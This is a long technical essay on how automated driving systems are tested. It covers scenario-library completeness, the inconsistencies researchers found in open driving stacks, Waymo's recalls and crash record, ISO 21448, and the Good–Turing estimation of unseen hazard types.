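| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The network's training set had 9,841 pieces. For a hypothetical type that makes up one in 1,000 pieces, that was more than enough with 64 categories but less than a third of the number needed with 128. Whether the recordings counted as complete therefore depended on how finely the network sorted them.

Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction with the earlier finding that the number of types makes no difference, but both results can hold if the time needed depends on the rarest category, as it did in the city list of 30 types. Finer sorting creates rarer categories. A category with a single example among 9,841 would take about 29,500 observations to see again with 95% certainty, close to the figure for 128 categories. When the imaginary type is much rarer than any known category, it determines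 the time needed, and the number of categories no longer affects it.

The exact numbers don't describe ordinary motorway traffic, because the team balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common. The team also ran far fewer simulations than its own formula required.

Coarse categories need less data but group dissimilar situations together. The typical example of each category resembled its members more closely with 253 categories than with 64, but predictions of the driver's next action were no better. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

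The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out another weakness of automatic sorting, which is that the categories can be only as complete as the features that describe the scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues' network received only positions and speeds, so it could not distinguish a truck from a car that moved in the same way. It also assigned every piece to the nearest existing category, so it would put a new kind of event in an old category, and the share of recordings that fit a category would stay at 100%.

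Developers can avoid choosing categories that flatter their results by defining the categories before they start counting. Each category should also be narrow enough that a car that handles one case in it will handle the others, though whether a car does so depends on its software.

### From one passed case to its neighbours

A test covers more than one exact set of speeds and distances only if its result also holds for similar cases. It often does; for example, a car that stops comfortably for an obstacle 50 metres away will probably also stop for one at 51 metres. This inference is weakest where the software switches from one decision to another.

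A car that needs 4 seconds to cross a junction can go safely when a car approaching at 15 metres per second is more than 60 metres away. If its software underestimates the crossing time as 3.8 seconds, it will go whenever the distance is more than 57 metres. It will pass tests at 45, 55, 65 and 75 metres, waiting in the first two and crossing safely in the last two, but it will crash if the other car is between 57 and 60 metres away.

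Li and colleagues found many failures of this kind when they tested eight open driving systems in simulation, varying the distances of other vehicles as the car merged, changed lanes or crossed junctions. Every system sometimes set off when it should have waited, in at least two of the four kinds of situation tested. At junctions with yield signs, one system, Transfuser, did so in 71.5% of its cases. A sensible test plan would therefore include many cases close to the point where the software changes its decision.

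Other failures were harder to predict. Five of the eight systems showed the pattern described earlier, passing a hard case and failing an easier one, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the situations affected. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that a system could pass a test and then fail it when they rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map, although the driving task was unchanged.

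Completing a manoeuvre safely did not even guarantee that a system would be safe if it started partway through. Apollo and Autoware needed 26 and 22 metres more, respectively, to stop from 27.5 metres per second when they started at that speed than when they reached it while braking from 30. Seven of the eight systems were inconsistent in this way when braking, and all eight when accelerating.

The tests used openly available systems in simple simulated encounters, so the failure rates may not apply to commercial robotaxis. But the results show that developers cannot assume consistency. Li and colleagues recommend designing software to be consistent, so that a few hard tests could cover a large range of easier ones. They doubt that anyone can guarantee consistency when a neural network does all the driving, and conclude that existing test methods cannot provide strong enough safety guarantees.

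DGITM's proposal for scenario lists relies on the same kind of consistency. Manufacturers would identify a "severity envelope" for each family of scenarios, consisting of the most extreme cases, reasoning that a car that is safe in those is safe in everything milder. That reasoning fails for the inconsistent systems. DGITM also mentions choosing test cases at random from inside the envelope, which is a useful check. By the rule of three, 300 random cases without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car fails in less than 1% of cases drawn the same way, though the tests could still miss a fault that appears only in a narrow range of conditions.

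### The dangerous share of a parameter space

Random sampling can also measure how much of a parameter space is dangerous for a particular car. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as an alternative to estimating crash rates, because it requires no data on how often each scenario occurs. The paper's volume-based method sets limits on speeds, gaps and accelerations, draws scenarios evenly within those limits, and calculates the share that are dangerous.

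The method represents every situation with at most three lanes and six other road users to keep the number of parameters manageable. It treats a pedestrian crossing the road as a road user who changes lanes with no forward speed, and a red light as a stationary vehicle.

In Zhou and colleagues' main single-lane test, the car followed another at an initial gap of 5 to 100 metres, with speeds of up to 40 metres per second. A scenario was dangerous if the time to collision fell to one second or less. With the same car and software, 3.6% of scenarios were dangerous when they lasted 0.2 seconds, and 17.2% when they lasted five seconds. Extending the largest gap to 200 metres would add many safe scenarios and probably lower the dangerous share. Zhou and colleagues state that this share is not a crash rate and that it includes many dangers no car could avoid.

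They argue that it can still rank cars, and that for highly automated ones the ranking will roughly match a ranking by crash rate. Their proof depends on the strong assumption that the scenarios in which only one of the two cars fails are about equally likely. If car A fails in 2% of the space, in scenarios that occur once in a billion kilometres, and car B fails in a different 1% that occurs once in a million, the method would rank B as safer, although B would fail 1,000 times as often.

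Zhou and colleagues ranked the cruise control of six production cars, using simple equations fitted to recordings of each. The car with the smallest dangerous share also had the shortest preferred following time, at less than half a second. Zhou and colleagues attribute its good result to a strong response to differences in speed. Another possible reason is that time to collision understates the danger of following closely, because it is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, however close they are.

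### Recorded traffic and expert lists

A library built from recordings can show how often situations occur and can include combinations that nobody would have thought of. Experts can add events that no test car has met, such as an encounter with a kangaroo, Hauer and colleagues' example of a single new object that can challenge a car. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that, with both approaches, developers have to justify either the completeness of their classification or whatever they leave out. Even a complete classification doesn't reduce the number of tests. Developers save effort only when they have good reasons to exclude whole classes.

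Developers can extend recorded data by altering it. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) describes a process that finds safety-relevant scenarios in motorway recordings and generates more critical versions of them. This can add speeds and gaps between vehicles that the recordings lack, but varying a recorded cut-in does not produce a different type of scenario.

The French approach, set out in DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), instead starts by describing what a scenario can contain. It divides a scenario into layers, lists possible descriptors for each, and combines them to generate a wide range of scenarios. The descriptors come from the system's design, accident records, risk analyses and notable events during driving. When a real accident does not fit the existing descriptors, the engineers add a new one and combine it with all the others, so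 a single accident can add many scenarios to the library.

DGITM's 2024 document acknowledges that generating scenarios does not show that the engineers have thought of everything reasonably foreseeable, that the car has a response to each scenario, or that its responses are safe. It also says that choosing a short list from the generated scenarios would take a mathematical rigour that is hard to achieve, and that a list based on expert opinion is hard to defend as representative.

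In September 2024, DGITM brought together French government departments and technical organisations to propose scenarios. The document suggests considering more than collisions between two vehicles, such as a second crash caused by the car's response to the first danger, or slowing down to let someone merge. The participants listed scenarios that were missing from the existing lists, so those lists had evidently not reached saturation.

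DGITM therefore proposes using a list mainly to find omissions. If a manufacturer has ignored a listed scenario that could occur within the car's ODD, an assessor has reason to suspect that it has overlooked other foreseeable situations. But dealing with every scenario on the list does not prove that the car is safe.

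## What have driverless fleets met that their testing did not prepare them for?

Driverless fleets now cover enough miles to meet rare situations regularly, so their failures test the methods developers used to approve them. In five well-known cases, the hazard was flood water, roadworks, a school bus, dead traffic lights or the aftermath of a crash. A serious scenario library would contain at least the first four. The public record suggests that the hazards are more ordinary than The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) implies, which describes Waymo's cars as running into new and unexpected situations for which they have no script. The failures came from variations, combinations, and parts of the operation that a test of the driving software leaves out.

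Waymo's recall filings describe each fault, the events that revealed it and the remedy, but not the tests the software went through before release. Outsiders so far cannot tell from them whether the scenario library lacked the situation, the simulator made it too easy, or the software failed a test and Waymo judged the risk to be small.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. The filing doesn't name the city, but Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Antonio service in late April after an unoccupied car entered a flooded lane and the water swept it into a creek. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

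The car had noticed the danger, so the fault lay in its response. Waymo's engineers had thought of floods, since the company showed a computer-generated one in February when it announced its World Model. The filing limits the fault to faster roads, which suggests that the problem was the combination of deep water and higher speed. Such a test is also hard to mark, because a car should drive through a shallow puddle but stop for a deep flood, and the two can look much the same from a distance.

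Waymo's first repair narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but did not change how the software responded to water. These restrictions work only if a warning comes before the flooding. On 20 May a storm hit Atlanta, and another unoccupied car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory. The company then halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. NHTSA had meanwhile asked for an amended filing because the original did not describe a final remedy.

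### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in the spring of 2026, even though any scenario library built on the six-layer model should include roadworks, which belong to the model's third layer.

The first six events were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that a passenger told CBS News the car sped up with police in the distance.

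The two groups of events would look alike in a list of scenarios, but their causes differed. In the Bay Area the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A simulation containing only roadworks would not expose the second fault, which appears only when there is another hazard to avoid at the same time. The measures Waymo took after Phoenix did not prevent that fault.

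Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and on 8 June decided to issue a recall. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it might be in one.

Seven cars made this mistake on one day because they all ran the same software. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. Fleet failures can therefore come in clusters, which makes statistics that treat each failure as independent look more precise than they are.

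### A software update and the school bus

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for these buses and then sometimes drove on while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and that feature had not caused the fault before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car to clear the path.

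Rerunning old encounters after each update should catch this kind of fault. But a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass, because the mistake came afterwards. The filing includes no details of the "successful validation" of the repair, and it does not show whether Waymo had rerun school-bus encounters before the August release.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, while looking into a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 passings, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates. Some of those five may have involved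 cars that had not yet been updated.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

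The recall addressed a software fault, but this failure came from a remote worker's wrong answer. A simulation that leaves out the remote staff, or assumes they always answer correctly, cannot reveal it.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. A single dark traffic light is an easy test case, because the car only has to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

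However, the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many arrived at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the area. The power failure also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says that its confirmation procedure dated from early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

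Size mattered because requests for help queue up when they arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At a steady 30 a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the last will wait another five minutes. Simulations of a single car at a dark junction would not show this delay, however many were run.

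Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent. A scenario library can include dark traffic lights, but a citywide shortage of remote staff doesn't fit because a scenario normally describes a short stretch of traffic. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

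### After the collision

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* counts this among the incidents that eroded public trust in driverless cars.

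Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road. Here the software had not determined that a person was under the car. Scenario libraries contain many pedestrians in the road, but a simulation that ends at impact never reaches the decision to pull over, which caused the additional harm. Of the five cases, this is the one engineers could most plausibly have left out altogether. The French transport ministry later proposed including second crashes caused by a car's response to the first danger, which would cover this case.

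### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Part I of the Michigan study reports that over 90% of driverless-car crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and gives this as a reason not to test mainly rare cases.

The "over 90%" figure is weaker than it sounds. Part I cites Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), which reports that about 5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened near roadworks or an earlier traffic incident, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. The figure probably comes from subtracting both from 100%, which leaves about 93%.

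Nearly half of the 2,100 crashes involved cars with only Level 2 driver assistance, which a person has to supervise. People were also driving many of the more automated cars when they crashed. Of the 67 crashes in which one of these cars rear-ended the vehicle in front, 72% happened in manual mode. The 93% also includes crashes in bad weather, since only 73% of all crashes happened in clear conditions.

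Rare conditions could still matter even if the figure were accurate. If roadworks made up 1% of driving and 5% of crashes, they would have about five times as many crashes per mile as other driving. A crash record can also list ordinary conditions when the cause was an unusual arrangement of vehicles, as with the roundabout fault that the Michigan team found in Autoware.

Part I is still right that developers need to test everyday driving thoroughly. Its companion paper, in which Autoware failed eight of 14 basic skills, gives better evidence for this. But crash records are a poor guide to which rare cases developers can ignore. The San Francisco gridlock and the school-bus passings that led to the recall would hardly appear in them, because the harm or danger was not a collision.

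Crash records show that driverless cars crash in different ways from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human ones. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas for human-driven vehicles the two were equally common. In same-direction sideswipes, driverless cars were standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles.

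Jang used a language model to classify the crashes, and it matched the reports' structured data on crash type only 74% of the time. The finding about rear-end crashes is more reliable because it comes directly from the structured data. A library based on human crashes would therefore contain many dangerous turns and too few cases in which someone runs into a stationary robotaxi.

### Waymo's crash record

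The recalls should be weighed against Waymo's very good record on injuries. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
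|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The counts were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals here are approximate because they treat the human rate as exact and the crashes as independent. The reductions are too large for chance to explain, so the main question is whether the human benchmark is fair.

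Waymo calculates its benchmark for human drivers from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

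The choice of district matters more. Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected under the benchmark. Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark there and 65% below it in Los Angeles. An error in the San Francisco benchmark would therefore change the overall result noticeably, though it could not remove the benefit in the other cities.

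Another criticism is that robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that nobody was on board in 52% of driverless crashes. In crashes serious enough for a fair comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

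The benchmark does not adjust for time of day. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it cannot calculate a separate crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The analysis is Waymo's own, but it relies on crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data. Jang also cites a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. This reduction is smaller than those Waymo reports for injuries.

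Waymo's results by type of crash also fit Jang's. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the 404 expected, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes than expected. Even a car that drives well has less control over whether other vehicles hit it than over whether it hits them.

### What the mileage can settle

These miles are enough to show that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the city streets where they operate, but not enough to show whether their death rate is also lower. By the rule of three, even 200 million miles without a death would leave a 95% upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

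At 271.3 million miles the limit would be 1.11, still just above the human rate of 1.09, and a single death would raise it to about 1.75. The comparison is rough because the human rate covers all American roads, including rural ones and freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes statistically, and it includes deaths in its count of serious injuries instead.

The record also averages over many versions of the software, and Waymo acknowledges that splitting it by release would weaken the statistics. A single release could still be tested on serious injuries. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a release would need to drive roughly 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. Waymo's fleet could cover that distance within weeks, but the release would already have to be in service.

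A good result would still leave some faults hidden. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway failures. The faulty school-bus software was in wide use from mid-September until November without causing a collision, so that release's crash rate would not have revealed the problem.

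## Can tests on known scenarios justify confidence about unforeseen ones?

A fleet's injury record becomes long enough to be useful only after its cars have carried passengers for years. Before release, a developer mostly has tests of situations that somebody recorded or imagined. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), requires the developer to show that the risk from all other situations is acceptable too.

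### The four areas of ISO 21448

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a truck has stopped in the lane, and tests show that the car stops behind it | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has tested the car behind a horse-drawn carriage, but it would follow one safely | Area 3: a certain reflection makes the car brake hard, and nobody has noticed |

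A scenario counts as hazardous if it leads the particular car being tested to behave dangerously, so a software update can move a scenario from one area to another. Engineers move a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2 by discovering it, and from Area 2 to Area 1 by changing the car so that it handles the scenario safely.

According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their danger, so halving the number of unknown hazards need not halve the risk. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the explicit treatment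 of unknown, unsafe scenarios the standard's main novelty.

The methods that ISO 21448 recommends for Area 3 include exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this driving and found none that could fully replace it. A developer who wants to rely mainly on scenario tests therefore needs an argument like this one:

1. The car handles the scenarios in the library well enough, given how often each occurs.
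2. The simulated results also hold on the road.
3. Types of situation missing from the library are rare, even taken together.
4. When the car meets one of them, it very seldom causes serious harm.
5. So the risk from unforeseen situations is small enough to accept.

Scenario tests and simulator checks support only the first two premises. The conclusion also needs evidence of how often the car will encounter unforeseen scenarios and how it will behave in them.

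### How often something new turns up

The missing mass is the total probability of all types not yet observed. The standard way to estimate it goes back to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

Suppose a developer has sorted *n* traffic events into types. If a type makes up a share *p* of all events, the chance that none of the *n* events belongs to it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected missing mass is therefore

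Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*,

where the sum runs over every type, seen or unseen. The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), because any of the *n* events could be the single sighting. Dividing by *n* gives

Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1),

which is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 events. One event more or less hardly matters in a long log, so the missing mass is approximately the number of types seen once divided by *n*. This is the Good–Turing estimate. The developer does not need to know how many types exist.

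Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, mention a more intuitive way to reach the same formula, which is to leave one event out of the log and look for its type among the rest. The event would have been new to anyone who had only the rest exactly when its type occurs once in the full log. The share of such events therefore estimates the chance that the next event will be new.

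Suppose a million kilometres of driving yield 100,000 events, and 40 types of event occur exactly once. The missing mass, which is the probability that the next event is of a type not yet seen, is then about 40/100,000, or 0.0004. Since there is an event every 10 km on average, a new type should appear about every 25,000 km. By chance, the count of 40 could easily have been 30 or 50, which would give about 33,000 or 20,000 km.

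### From new events to deaths

Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 92 million miles, or 148 million km. A car that met a new type of event every 25,000 km would meet about 5,900 such events over that distance. To be no deadlier than human drivers, it could cause a death in at most about 1 in 5,900 of these events, even if it never killed anyone in a familiar situation.

Road testing cannot establish this any faster than it can establish the death rate itself. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 17,700 new-type events without a death. At one event every 25,000 km, that would take 443 million km (275 million miles), the same distance that made test driving impractical. Separating how often new situations occur from how deadly they are saves no driving unless the developer has other evidence about how the car behaves in them.

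### What the estimate assumes

Like Hauer and colleagues' rule for when to stop collecting data, the Good–Turing estimate assumes that events are independent and come from the same traffic that the car will meet later. But one storm may flood ten streets, and a test fleet would then log ten floods in a day and none for the rest of the year. Flooding would not count as a type seen only once, although the log may lack many other hazards that are just as rare. Such clustering makes the estimate too low. Counting each storm as one event would help.

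As with coverage, engineers have to define the categories before they count. Finer categories raise the estimate. A network like Roßberg and colleagues', which has no category for new events, would never record a new type.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors into increasingly fine categories. They began with 14 activities, then divided these by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, which gave 78 categories. Each division left more of the data in categories with few examples. With still finer categories, about 95% of the data was in categories with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

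Requiring several examples of each type also makes sense for driving, because one recording of a situation is a weak basis for a test. But Pal and colleagues calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give any unseen type a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the data are spread across types and does not estimate how often something entirely new will occur.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can estimate the missing mass to within any chosen percentage for every distribution of types. Their proof uses two distributions that can produce identical logs, although the missing mass is 40% larger in one than in the other. An error of 40% would be tolerable here because the other uncertainties are larger.

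The Good–Turing estimate does meet this strict standard for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare types together make up a substantial share of events. This is the case that worries safety engineers most. Ayed and Battiston (2018) showed in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* that essentially no other method improves faster for these distributions as data accumulate.

### The heavy-tail argument

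Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that developers may never make a car safe by driving it and fixing failures as they occur. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and asks what a billion miles of testing would achieve. The first two rows of the table are his examples, and the third is a more extreme case. Within each row, all the hazards are equally rare.

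| Number of hazards | Each occurs once per | Different hazards found in a billion miles | Miles between surprises after fixing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million miles | Practically all 100 | Practically no surprises left |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | About 1,000 | 1.01 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion miles | About 1,000 | 1.001 million |

If a car faces a million equally risky hazards, a developer who fixes 1,000 of them removes only 0.1% of the risk. The work looks productive because each fix solves a real problem, but the car is hardly any safer.

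A good log would show which row applies. With 100 types of hazard, each would turn up about ten times in a billion miles, and almost none would turn up just once. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new type would then be 99%, which is correct.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to ISO 21448. If the hazards have a heavy tail, it may cost too much to find enough of the unknown ones to reach high confidence, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe.

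The argument assumes that each fix removes only one hazard. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, defends this assumption on the grounds that the number of unusual combinations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and that each resulting problem is different. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives an example in which every element is familiar. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should soon drive on, but if a road worker is holding up a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait for the worker to turn the sign.

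But one fix can remove many hazards. Software that learns to tell a fixed pole from a hand-held one will handle thousands of scenes with different workers, streets and weather. However, a fix may not work even for the problem it targets. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

### The tail's real shape

In his 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a heavy tail could defeat the approach of driving until the car fails and then fixing the failure. In his newer essay, he writes more confidently that companies have realised there are too many edge cases to catch them all. But he defines an edge case so broadly that it includes any mistake a driverless car makes without an equipment defect. Under that definition, a count of mistakes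 cannot show how many different hazards there are.

In the public record, Waymo's cars repeatedly made the same mistakes with roadworks and school buses, which suggests that some of the risk from driverless cars comes from a fairly small number of common hazards. But a company is more likely to recall its cars over a repeated fault than over one that has happened once, so recalls probably understate the risk from rare ones.

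Waymo's cars have had very few crashes that caused serious injury or death, and that count includes any crashes caused by unforeseen situations. This is strong evidence that such situations were not very dangerous overall for those cars in those cities, however many kinds there are and however rare each kind is. The record is weaker evidence about a new automated driving system or a new city.

A developer could measure the shape directly if the frequencies of its event types follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. As driving accumulates, the share of known types that have occurred only once settles near a constant *α* between 0 and 1, and the missing mass falls in proportion to *n*^(*α* − 1). In the example, if the 40 types seen once belong to a library of 400, *α* is about 0.1. Ten times as much driving would then make new types about eight times rarer, or one every 200,000 km.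 If the library has only 50 types, *α* is about 0.8, and the same extra driving would lengthen the interval to only about 40,000 km. Outsiders cannot do this calculation from Waymo's crash data, which are sorted by type of crash rather than by how unfamiliar the situation was.

### Weighted and generated scenarios

Oversampling dangerous encounters does not help with hazards that the traffic model leaves out. If the model assigns zero probability to a mattress falling off a truck, the natural probability *f* in the weight *f*/*q* is zero. Engineers can still add falling mattresses to the test, but the resulting crashes will add nothing to the estimated crash rate.

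*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) describes generative models that learn the distribution of recorded scenarios and draw unseen ones from it. The Michigan team's simulated town produced a roundabout encounter that nobody had planned, and it exposed a real fault in Autoware. Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" is therefore too strong.

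Still, a generator produces situations at the rates in its own model. Suppose something occurs once in a million real events, but the model gives it a chance of one in a trillion. A billion generated events would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. If the model gives it a probability of zero, no amount of simulation will produce it. Engineers can request a rare event directly, such as an elephant in Waymo's World Model, but only if they have already thought of it.

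Someone also has to decide what the car should have done. A program can detect a simulated collision, but it cannot determine whether the car was right to pass a worker's stop sign unless someone has given it the rule.

Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed scenario generation techniques and concluded that the scenarios they produced did not meet the requirements implied by ISO 21448, though the review predates the latest generators. DGITM gives scenario generation the more modest purpose of reducing the number of unknown scenarios, not assessing how critical they are, and generated worlds are well suited to that purpose.

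### Confidence levels for a scenario catalogue

Damm and Galbas (2018), in *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation*, proposed a way to attach a confidence level to a whole catalogue of tests. A learning program searches a database of recorded traffic and accidents for hazards that explain the accidents, and refines the list whenever an explanation is inadequate. A wet road, for instance, doesn't explain why a car left a bend and hit a tree, but water deep enough to cause aquaplaning does. The search ends when the chance that it has missed a contributing hazard in the database is below a chosen limit. Engineers then build the catalogue from these hazards in a similar way.

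Damm and Galbas argue that a finite catalogue of scenarios can be enough because traffic has an underlying structure, without which people could not learn to drive. This is a good reply to the idea that every rare hazard needs its own fix, but it applies only to software that has learned that structure. The open driving systems that passed hard tests but failed easier ones of the same kind evidently had not learned it.

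The confidence level also applies only to the database. If a hazard occurs once in a billion kilometres and the database covers 10 million, there is a 99% chance that the hazard is missing, in which case no analysis of the recordings will reveal it. Damm and Galbas say that their guarantee holds as long as real traffic matches the database's distributions, and that the catalogue would not be enough to approve cars in places with significantly different hazards. They expect new risky situations to appear after approval, and suggest that an independent public body collect data on them from all manufacturers.

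### Holding back whole categories

Developers can test how well a car copes with unfamiliar situations by leaving out a whole category of scenarios, such as those with animals or level crossings, while they train and tune the software, then testing the finished software on that category. Holding back individual scenarios at random makes the test much easier, because close copies of them remain in the training data.

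The best scenarios for testing how the software handles unforeseen events are the types that have occurred only once, which Good–Turing estimation treats as stand-ins for types not yet seen. The developer can rerun each event with the software from the day before, when that type had not yet been seen, and vary the speeds and distances thousands of times.

These variations show how badly one type of event could go, but they don't increase the number of types. If the car caused no serious harm in any of the 40 types, then by the rule of three it could still fail in up to 7.5% of new types. The target in the example is more than 400 times lower, at 1 in 5,900, or 0.017%. A bad result would be more conclusive, because if the car caused serious harm in ten of the 40, the developer would know that it does not cope well with new situations.

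### Fallbacks that work without recognition

A car can avoid hitting an elephant without recognising it. Koopman's 2018 talk describes a design that pairs a "doer" with a "checker". The doer, which may rely on machine learning, decides how to drive. The checker is simpler, conventional software that allows only actions known to be safe and otherwise triggers a safety response. For example, it might forbid any speed at which the car could not stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear. This rule works equally well whatever the obstacle is.

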